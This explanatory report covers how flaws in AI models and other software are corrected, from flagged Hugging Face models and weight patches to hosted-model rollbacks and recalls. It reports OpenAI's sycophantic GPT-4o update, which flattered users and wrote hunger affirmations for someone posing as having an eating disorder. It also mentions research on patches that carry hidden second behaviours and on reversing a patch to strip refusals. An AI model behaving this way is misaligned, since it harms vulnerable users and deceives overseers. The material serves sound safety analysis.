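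For 289 of the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether code that loads the model would open the file in a way that could trigger the flaw. In 553 of the 554 relevant places they identified, the code lacked or disabled the safeguard. None of the recurring patterns they found in how programs handled flagged models included a check on where the file came from or whether someone had altered it. Such checks are evidently not routine, though a search for recurring patterns can miss a precaution that only a few developers take.

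Nguyen and colleagues recorded which model names were in the code when they searched, but not when each developer had added them or when Protect AI had flagged the model. Their data therefore show that developers' code contained the names of flagged models, but don't establish their claim that developers adopt these models despite public warnings. A developer might have chosen a model in 2023, a year before the warning, and never looked at it again.

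The figures also don't measure how many developers responded to a warning, because the count of 5,040 leaves out projects that removed a flagged model before the search. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes, so researchers could work out how many projects added a flagged model after the warning and how many removed one.

The 419 derivatives are not necessarily dangerous either. Fine-tuning passes on the parent's weights, but the new owner saves them in a new file, which might not contain the harmful instructions from the old one. A hidden change to the model's design is more likely to survive because derivatives usually keep their parent's design. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, about 10%. The true share could be higher, since scanners don't check every model. One popular sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had 24 derivatives, most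 of them unscanned.

Most flagged models don't seem to have inherited their flaws. Of the 3,765 with a named parent, only 57 had a parent that Protect AI had also flagged. Counting from parents to derivatives gives 43 instead, perhaps because the two counts include different kinds of derivative. The study is therefore better evidence about developers who continue to name a flawed model than about flaws passing from parent models to their derivatives.

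### How often projects change their models

Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed projects over time, which isn't possible with a single search. They gathered 4,988 releases from 323 projects and compared the models named in each release with those named in the next. They counted only the period after a project first used a model, which left 2,814 pairs of successive releases. The models changed in 406 of those pairs.

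They applied the same method to ordinary software libraries in the same projects. Libraries are a useful comparison because developers have long had tools for keeping them up to date.

| | AI models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with at least one change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
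| Updates to a new version | not measured | 38.9% |

Libraries changed more than two and a half times as often as models, but part of the gap comes from the method. Almost 39% of the library changes were updates to a new version, and the method couldn't detect such updates for models. If an owner replaced the weights under the same name, the project's code wouldn't change. Model names offered little help, since only 86 of the 539 included a version number. Projects probably also use more libraries than models, which makes it more likely that at least one library changes in any release.

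Removals are a fairer test because they don't depend on version numbers. The 2,814 pairs came from 451 series of releases, since some projects maintain more than one. Developers removed a library at least once in 35.5% of the series, but a model in only 8.2%. Projects have more libraries than models to remove, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the rarity of model removals suggests that developers tend to keep a model once they start using it. In series where the number of models grew, it typically doubled.

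Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted every place where the code named a model, so they recorded an addition even when a second part of a project began using a model the project already used. If a model was named twice in one release and once in the next, they recorded a removal, although the project still used the model.

The more serious limitation is that nobody recorded whether a fix was available. A project that kept the same model through ten releases may have ignored ten corrections, or may have had none to adopt. The 14.4% is the rate at which projects changed their models for any reason, so the rate at which developers adopt fixes could be higher or lower.

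Developers explained only 328 of the 1,426 changes, in places such as commit messages, the short notes that accompany changes to code. The most common reason, given for 120 changes, was to add a new function. Just four changes were a response to poor or inconsistent output from a model, and 11 followed an update to a model or to software it relied on. Developers may have had similar reasons for some of the changes they didn't explain.

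These projects, all written mainly in Python, were also better maintained than most. They published releases regularly and had been active since January 2025. The sample excluded abandoned projects, whose developers would be even less likely to replace a faulty model.

### Why developers keep the models they have

Developers often have good reasons to leave a model alone. Yasmin and colleagues point out that updating or retraining a model can change its behaviour in unpredictable ways. Suppose a bank uses a model to score customers' messages from 0 to 1 and sends any complaint above 0.8 to a manager. A new version judges complaints more accurately but gives higher scores overall, so twice as many messages reach the manager. The bank would need to test the new version and choose a new threshold before it could benefit from the fix.

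Developers delay updates to ordinary libraries for similar reasons. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite earlier studies in which developers mentioned the extra work, frequent new releases and the fear that an update would break their software. Updating models is more difficult because their behaviour is harder to check. Developers attributed 107 of the 328 model changes they explained to gaps in testing. Sometimes a team added a second model just to test its software. One project did this to check how its software split text in nine African languages, and the team would have to repeat some of that testing after each update.

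A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the old model with the same weights, errors included. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or from something else.

Pinning can also protect a project from attack. If someone takes over an owner's account and uploads a harmful file, an unpinned program may fetch it automatically. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face recommends pinning a specific version for safety. A developer who follows this advice needs another way to learn about fixes.

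For ordinary libraries, developers can rely on tools such as Dependabot, which compare a project's libraries with published security warnings and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues say that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or aren't mature. They suggest putting warnings in the software that downloads models, since many programs depend on the same few download functions. Those warnings would reach developers who never visit a model's page, but not those who downloaded the files long ago and now load them from their own computers.

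Fear of changed behaviour is a weaker excuse for leaving a security flaw in a model file, because the owner can save the same weights in safetensors, a format that can't carry hidden instructions, and the model will give the same answers. Yet only four of the sentiment classifier's 24 derivatives had moved to that format.

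## Can one patch repair many derivatives?

A developer can make one patch from a base model and add it to the model's derivatives without retraining them. In a test published in November 2026, such a patch made small derivatives safer on average, but three of them got worse overall. A group of larger derivatives lost slightly more than it gained.

### Adding the fix to the derivative

The simplest patch is a list of differences between two sets of weights. Call the base model's weights $B$. A company fine-tunes the base, which changes the weights by $d$, so its derivative is $B + d$. Later the developer finds an error and corrects the base by changing its weights by $f$. The company can add the same change to its own model:

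$$(B + d) + f$$

If this works, the company's model keeps its specialisation and gains the fix. The developer needs only the old and corrected bases to calculate $f$. The company can add $f$ without its original training data, and can remove the patch by subtracting $f$.

The order of addition does not matter, so the company would also get $B + d + f$ by adding its specialisation to the corrected base. Experiments that move old fine-tuning onto a newer base are therefore also evidence about patching.

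The derivative must have the same architecture as the base, or some numbers in $f$ will have no corresponding weight. The two models also need a shared ancestor, because a weight in the same position in an unrelated model may have a different function. $d$ and $f$ must also not interfere with each other.

Here is an invented example with two weights. The base is (2, 5), and the error appears whenever the first weight is above 1. The developer's fix is (−2, 0), which turns the base into (0, 5). One company's specialisation is (0, 3), and it works as long as the second weight is at least 7. The patched derivative is (0, 8), which has both the specialisation and the fix. Another company's specialisation is (3, 0), and it needs a first weight of at least 4. Its patched derivative is:

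(2, 5) + (3, 0) + (−2, 0) = (3, 5)

The patch fails because the first weight is still high enough to cause the error but too low for the specialisation. In a real model, changes to different weights can also interfere with each other, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

A full list of differences contains as many numbers as the model, so it may be no quicker to download. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a way to shrink the list by storing only whether each weight goes up or down, plus a shared step size for each row or column. If a derivative is quantized, a small correction could disappear in the rounding, so its owner might have to patch the full-precision model and quantize it again.

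### Moving fine-tuning between versions

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this arithmetic on Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of Llama 3.0 Instruct, the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Then they added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model, with no further training.

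| | Maths word problems | Harder maths | Following instructions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the difference from 3.0 | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% | 72.9% |

The patched model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. On harder maths, though, it scored about the same as the older Llama 3.0 Instruct (28.8%), which suggests that it gained only the abilities that the older fine-tuning provided. Moving the difference the other way, from 3.1 to 3.0, raised the score on maths word problems from 55.6% to 82.8%.

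Another of their experiments is closer to what a derivative's owner would face. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish, then added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a knowledge exam in the same language, the Malagasy model rose from 30.8% to 32.3% and the Sinhala model from 29.0% to 32.3%, while the Turkish model stayed at 43.2%. But Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 33.0% in Sinhala without any specialisation, so the Sinhala model's owner would have done slightly better to abandon the derivative.

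Transfer failed badly between distant versions. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same maths examples. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on word problems before fine-tuning. Adding the change that fine-tuning made to the snapshot just before it raised this to 77.1%, compared with 75.5% from fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Adding the change from the earliest snapshot instead cut the score to 19.6%.

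All five snapshots had the same architecture and came from the same training run, so sharing both does not guarantee that a patch will transfer. Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works best when models made by linearly interpolating between two versions' weights also perform well. Further fine-tuning raised the 19.6% score to 78.6%, but that requires training data, which the patch was supposed to make unnecessary.

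These experiments measured abilities such as maths, not whether an error disappeared. A partial gain in maths is still useful, but a model that gives the wrong drug dose half as often still needs correcting. Edits to single facts may be especially hard to transfer to derivatives. For example, a ROME edit may have less effect on a derivative if fine-tuning has changed the key the model produces for the edited subject.

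### When the weights no longer line up

Many derivatives consist of a base model and a small LoRA addition. Their owners could try loading the same addition onto a corrected base, but this can fail even when the architecture hasn't changed. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a maths addition for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and then used it with Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on word problems fell from 81.0% to 40.0%, while a coding addition's score on one test rose from 62.8% to 75.6% after the same move. The owner of one derivative therefore can't rely on another owner's experience.

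Gu and colleagues found that the update had mostly changed how the models used their feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge. So they switched off random parts of these layers while training the addition, which taught it to depend on them less. An addition trained this way scored 84.6% on the new base, almost matching the 84.9% for one trained on that base from the start. The owner has to use this method before the update arrives, so it can't help existing additions.

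Transferring a patch between separately trained base models is even harder, because units with similar functions may appear in a different order in each model. Suppose two units have weights (3, 1) in one model, and the matching units are in reverse order in another, with weights (1, 3). A patch of (2, 0) for the first model should become (0, 2) for the second.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) present TransFusion, a method that finds the best matching order and rearranges the patch accordingly. It needs no training data, and once two base models are matched, the same match works for any number of patches. They tested it on two image models with the same architecture but different training data. Adding a patch for reading house numbers without rearranging it cut accuracy by 22 points, while rearranging it first raised accuracy by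 3.6 points. Across four image tasks, TransFusion's gains ranged from 0.2 to 5 points.

Most of the specialisation was still lost. With the rearranged patch, the new base scored only about 50% on house numbers, while the fine-tuned model had scored well above 95%. A correction that transferred this poorly would leave most of the error in place.

### A patch placed before the input

A patch can also leave the model's weights unchanged. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a short prefix that goes before everything the user types. The prefix is as long as 50 tokens but consists of trained numbers rather than words. A company that sells a model could send the prefix to its customers, who could remove it if it caused problems.

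For Llama 2 7B, the patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model. Training took 1.7 hours, and the patch increased the computation needed for each answer by about 2.5%. To make the patch, the team first trained the prefix to imitate a safer model's answers, then to favor those answers over the original model's. They needed only the safer model's text, not its weights.

The main test used prompts known to provoke toxic text. The team generated 25 answers to each prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic answer:

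| Model | No patch | Written instruction to be safe | Patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The patch worked far better than a written instruction, and on two of the models it outperformed the safer model it had imitated. Other patches reduced gender bias and made models refuse harmful requests. But the toxicity patches made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama 3 and by smaller amounts for the other two.

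Combining patches was difficult. When Arif and colleagues tried it on Llama 2, the toxicity patch alone left 43% of test prompts producing toxic answers, much worse than the 12.5% in the main test. After they averaged it with a bias patch, every prompt again produced a toxic answer. Training a second prefix to follow the first left 83% of prompts producing toxic answers. The best method left 58%, and involved training one prefix on toxicity and then on bias while repeating some of the toxicity examples. A supplier with several errors to fix would therefore have to retrain and retest a combined patch each time it added a fix.

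The team trained a separate prefix for each model, so these results don't show whether a prefix trained for a base model would work on its derivatives.

### One safety patch, many derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, did test one patch on many derivatives. They wanted to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. Their patch comes from an aligned base, meaning a version trained to refuse harmful requests. They recorded its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of one, is a direction $v$. The patch changes a grid of weights $W$ by:

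$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{T}W)$$

The patch strengthens the part of the layer's output that points along $v$. For example, if $v$ is (1, 0), $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the output is (5, 3), the patched output is (6, 3). In a derivative the effect is approximate, because the developer calculates the change from the base model's weights. For the small models, finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single chip.

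The team made one patch for each base model and tested it on public derivatives, most of them fine-tuned by other people. The table shows the average change in percentage points, and a positive number is always an improvement.

| Base of the derivatives | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
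| Llama 3.2 1B (8 derivatives) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch made all four groups safer on average, but the models also refused more harmless requests. This side effect was greater in the larger models, though size may not be the reason, since the team set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for them and 0.2 for the small ones. Despite the average gains, three of the eight small Llama derivatives got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

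The team changed the harmless prompts used to make the patch and retested one of those three. Its overall result went from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. A better patch may therefore be possible, but adjusting it for each derivative would lose much of the benefit of making only one.

Han and Takahashi also tested RESTA, an earlier method that applies the $B + d + f$ arithmetic directly. It subtracts an unsafe version of the base from the aligned version and adds half the difference to each derivative. On the eight Llama derivatives, RESTA matched the new patch's average gain of 2.3 points. Its safety gain was smaller, at 5.9 points, but the models answered slightly more harmless requests than before. This is good evidence that a weight difference can correct behaviour in models its maker didn't train, though the correction is far from complete.

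The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge instead of the majority vote sometimes turned a safety gain into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same collections as the prompts used to make the patch, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of requests.

### Who would install it, and who would test it?

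At least one weight patch, p50c, is already public. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*. It changes 130,188 weights in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it from getting stuck in repetitive loops, and had raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But p50c was first made to show that one language model could edit another, and the study tested it only on the base model, not on derivatives. Han and Takahashi plan to release their patches in stages after a review for misuse, because someone could reverse the sign of a patch to weaken a model's refusals.

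They imagine a library with one patch for each base. A company about to use a derivative would identify its base, load the matching patch and then decide whether the model was safe enough to release. The patches use the same format as LoRA additions, so existing software can load and remove them. But the company has to know which base the derivative came from, and Hugging Face's tags don't record the base's version. If the derivative's owner doesn't install the patch, everyone who downloads the model has to install it separately, and developers seldom change the models they use. Some owners wouldn't want a safety patch. Someone had deliberately removed the refusals from one of the Llama derivatives in the test.

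A digital signature could show who issued a patch and that nobody had altered it since. Users can also check exactly which weights a patch changes. With p50c, Yang, Huang and colleagues reproduced the patched model exactly by adding the published difference to the base. Neither check shows how the patch affects the model's behaviour. Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* that a patch can deliver the promised improvement and also add a behaviour that the expected test doesn't reveal. Users would therefore have to trust the issuer or have someone independent examine the patch.

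Someone also has to test the patch in each derivative. Han and Takahashi looked for a shortcut by measuring how far each derivative's internal direction for refusal had drifted from the base model's, but the drift didn't predict how much the patch would help. One derivative that had drifted far gained 6.5 points overall, while another that had barely drifted gained 0.1. They recommend testing every derivative with and without the patch before releasing it where safety matters, and treating an untested patch as a stopgap at best.

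The base model's developer can't do all this testing, because many derivatives are private and only their owners know what they are for. An owner who tests only the repaired behaviour could miss serious damage. When Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a LoRA addition on top of p50c's base model, the resulting model solved almost every problem of the kinds it was trained on, but its accuracy on related questions about distance was at most 2%, compared with more than 90% for p50c. The developer could help by publishing, with the patch, the questions that exposed the original error. The owner would then need to write tests only for the derivative's specialisation.

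## When a provider fixes a hosted model, are its users put right?

A provider can replace a hosted model for all its users within about a day, without users installing anything. But the replacement may not fix the fault, and it doesn't correct answers people have already received. No AI provider appears to have written to individual users to say that earlier answers were wrong.

A hosted model is the easiest kind to correct. Someone using a chatbot gets the corrected version with her next question, while the owner of a derivative model has to install and test a patch.

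### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the word for models that pursue human approval above all else, often through flattery or agreement. The problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT wrote some, according to a Bloomberg report described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

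OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching feedback, it concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because a faster switch might have made the service unstable.

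The fault therefore lasted about five days, whereas journals typically take more than two years to retract a paper. OpenAI could also act in two stages, with a rough fix within hours and a better one the next day.

OpenAI had missed several warnings before the release. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company's checks before release did not test for sycophancy. The tests it ran had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went with those results over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

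OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more specific explanation on 2 May, it said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so a trial of whether users liked the model was poorly suited to catching this fault.

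OpenAI told users little while the faulty version was running. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. In the first of its two posts about the problem, OpenAI said that users were now on an earlier, more balanced version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them probably never saw either post. Neither post mentions contacting users about the answers they had received or includes advice for anyone who had acted on them.

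OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. It published no measurements of how sycophantic the restored version was.

### Customers who choose their version

A company that had pinned an earlier release of GPT-4o would have avoided the sycophantic update. But if the fault had been in the pinned release, the rollback would not have helped that company.

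Providers usually announce retirements well in advance. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave customers three months, from 14 April to 14 July that year, to stop using a preview of GPT-4.5. Google Cloud lists a retirement date for each stable release. After a model's retirement date, requests to it fail, so customers have to switch.

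A long notice period gives customers time to test the replacement, but a known error can do more damage in the meantime. A retirement notice typically includes the shutdown date and a suggested newer model. It doesn't have to list the old model's errors, so a customer may switch without learning of any reason to recheck the work it did with the old one.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

AI providers rarely publish evidence about whether a fix worked after release. Carmakers in the United States have less choice about this, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and can investigate a repair. When a manufacturer reports a safety defect and fixes it, this legally counts as a recall, even if the fix is a software update that doesn't require a garage visit.

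Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that responds to traffic with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

The update reached almost all of them. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had dealt with 1,821,966 vehicles (89.7%) by the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by the end of 2025. The share among cars still on the road may be higher, because some of the remaining 23,728 may no longer be in use. The report lists no vehicles as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million cars over two years.

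NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall (NHTSA, *EA22002 Close Resume*) and at the same time opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. The new investigation began on 25 April 2024, about four months after the recall (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then the agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, the agency sorted the 20 crashes by type:

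- In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In six, it lost grip on a slippery road.
- In five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which switched off automatic steering but left cruise control running.

A driver in the last situation may think the car is still steering itself. As part of the recall, Tesla addressed this confusion by adding a setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of a lever. With this setting on, an accidental override also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises she has to take over. But the setting was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Tesla could therefore count a car as repaired even if its driver had never turned the setting on.

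NHTSA had other concerns. It tested updated and original cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when they began warning an inattentive driver. After the recall, Tesla had also changed how sensitively the car checked the driver's attention just after Autopilot was switched on, which was part of the remedy. It had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and the agency wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

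Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because it may have prevented many others. The count also means little unless we know how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy was adequate.

### Waymo and the school buses

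Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, resembles the provider of a hosted model even more closely than Tesla does, because it owns all the affected vehicles and can update them without asking anyone.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

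Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved.

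Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December and had no owners to notify. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

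The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo sent it a reassuring letter about software updates on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it yet.

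An incident on 12 January 2026 can't be explained that way. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

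Waymo's fix changed how the software chose between staying put and getting out of a bus's way. The fix could work perfectly and still not prevent this incident, because a person made the immediate mistake, which left the children at the bus stop no safer than if the software had made it. A correction aimed at one cause of an error can leave other causes in place, which is a reason to keep counting the errors themselves after the fix.

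NHTSA kept counting violations, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but this alone doesn't show whether the fix helped, because the period before it was much shorter. Waymo's cars had the fault for only about two months before the update, and the inquiry opened almost a year after it. If, hypothetically, there were 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 20 in the ten months after it, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 2. The real numbers might show an improvement or none at all. NHTSA referred only to "a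 large number" of incidents, and the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Even if the rate fell, the update did not end the problem.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and many violations never lead to a citation, as with the first known incident in Waymo's own filing. The inquiry is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

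Software updates can also look successful under similar scrutiny. In early 2022, Tesla released an update for cars that braked unexpectedly. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened its investigation that year, but received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the start of July, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The agency then closed its investigation of 695,000 vehicles because it had found the hazard to be low (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). Drivers may also have stopped reporting the problem, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the update helped.

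### Corrected information still influences people

Even if the fix works and the provider tells users that an earlier answer was wrong, they may still rely on that answer. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, in which people keep using information in their reasoning after learning that it is false.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet where the fire started, and then read a later correction saying the closet had been empty. They then answered questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still mentioned the paint or the gas, including people who could recall the correction.

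People who read the correction immediately after the false message relied on the paint and gas as much as those who read it later in the story. Participants used the false information less when the messages also supplied evidence of arson. The paint and gas had explained the fire, and a correction that only removed them left it unexplained.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). They found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information, but the average remaining effect was small, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale where zero means no effect and −1 the strongest possible. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

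An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, found that much more influence remained after a correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, so they helped a great deal but left much of the influence in place. The two reviews pooled different experiments, and both found that some influence survives a correction, but they leave its usual size very uncertain.

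Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they gave a coherent account of what had happened, fitted the audience's existing views, and came from the source of the original mistake. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times or had believed it for a while before being corrected. The finding about delay doesn't contradict Johnson and Seifert, whose "late" correction came only a few messages after the error.

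An AI provider is well placed to correct a mistake in one respect, because it is the source. A good notice would arrive quickly, identify the wrong statement and give the right one with a reason. This is straightforward for a wrong drug dose. It is harder for a retracted study, which may leave no right answer to offer, and harder still for sycophancy. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to quit her job, it did not necessarily tell her anything false. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs also persisted more strongly when people had thought of reasons for them, and a long conversation with an agreeable chatbot gives people many chances to do that.

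### Finding the people who got the wrong answer

A provider that wants to tell people about old answers has to know who received them. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have done this fairly simply by sending a general warning to every account that used the model between 24 and 29 April. That requires only a record of who used which version and when.

Most users would have had no use for a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million accounts used a faulty version and one in 1,000 received a harmful answer. A warning to everyone would reach all 100,000 affected people, but also 99.9 million others, many of whom would learn to ignore the next warning. Emails telling scientists about retracted papers changed little, even though every recipient had cited one.

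To send a more precise notice, the provider has to search old conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and many would object to a company keeping those conversations longer, or reading them, to send corrections. The notice itself could also reveal private information, for example if someone else in the house read an email headed "Our earlier advice about your eating disorder".

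Anthropic ran into part of this problem in 2025, when three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reported that one fault had affected at least one message from about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period. Anthropic's records were therefore good enough to estimate how many users were affected, but the company said its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, which made the faults harder to investigate. It had good reason to keep those rules, because they protect users the rest of the time.

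Some of the conflict is avoidable. A provider could store the version number with each answer and display a warning when the user reopens an affected conversation. It could also have a program check a user's history, but only if the user asks. Neither measure would reach someone who had copied the answer into a report and deleted the chat.

Notifying users is harder still when they reach the model through another company. If a shop's customer-service chatbot runs on a hosted model, the provider knows the shop but usually not the shop's customers. It can tell the shop that a version was faulty, but the shop would then have to find the affected conversations, which it may not have kept. The provider may not have them either. In 2025, for example, OpenAI normally kept business customers' requests for no more than 30 days, and some customers had arranged for it to keep none.

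### Giving kidney patients their time back

American transplant hospitals have shown that an institution can repair the consequences of a faulty calculation. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that uses a blood test result and the patient's age and sex. Until recently, the common formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients. One widely used version, from 2009, multiplied it by 1.159.

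The adjustment could delay a transplant. Patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or below, and more waiting time generally gives them a higher priority. Take a patient whose estimate would be 18 without the adjustment:

18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

A Black patient with this result would not qualify until her kidneys got worse, while a white patient of the same age and sex would qualify at once.

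The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for transplants in the United States, banned the race-based calculation in 2022. This corrected future estimates but left thousands of people on the list with less waiting time than they should have had. So the network added a second rule, which took effect in January 2023. It gave hospitals a year to tell their kidney patients about the change, look through the records of Black patients on the list, and request extra waiting time for everyone who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula.

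By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for additional waiting time, an average of two years each, according to the Associated Press article *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* (2024). One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned from her hospital that she should have joined the transplant list in 2015 instead of 2019. She received a kidney in July 2023.

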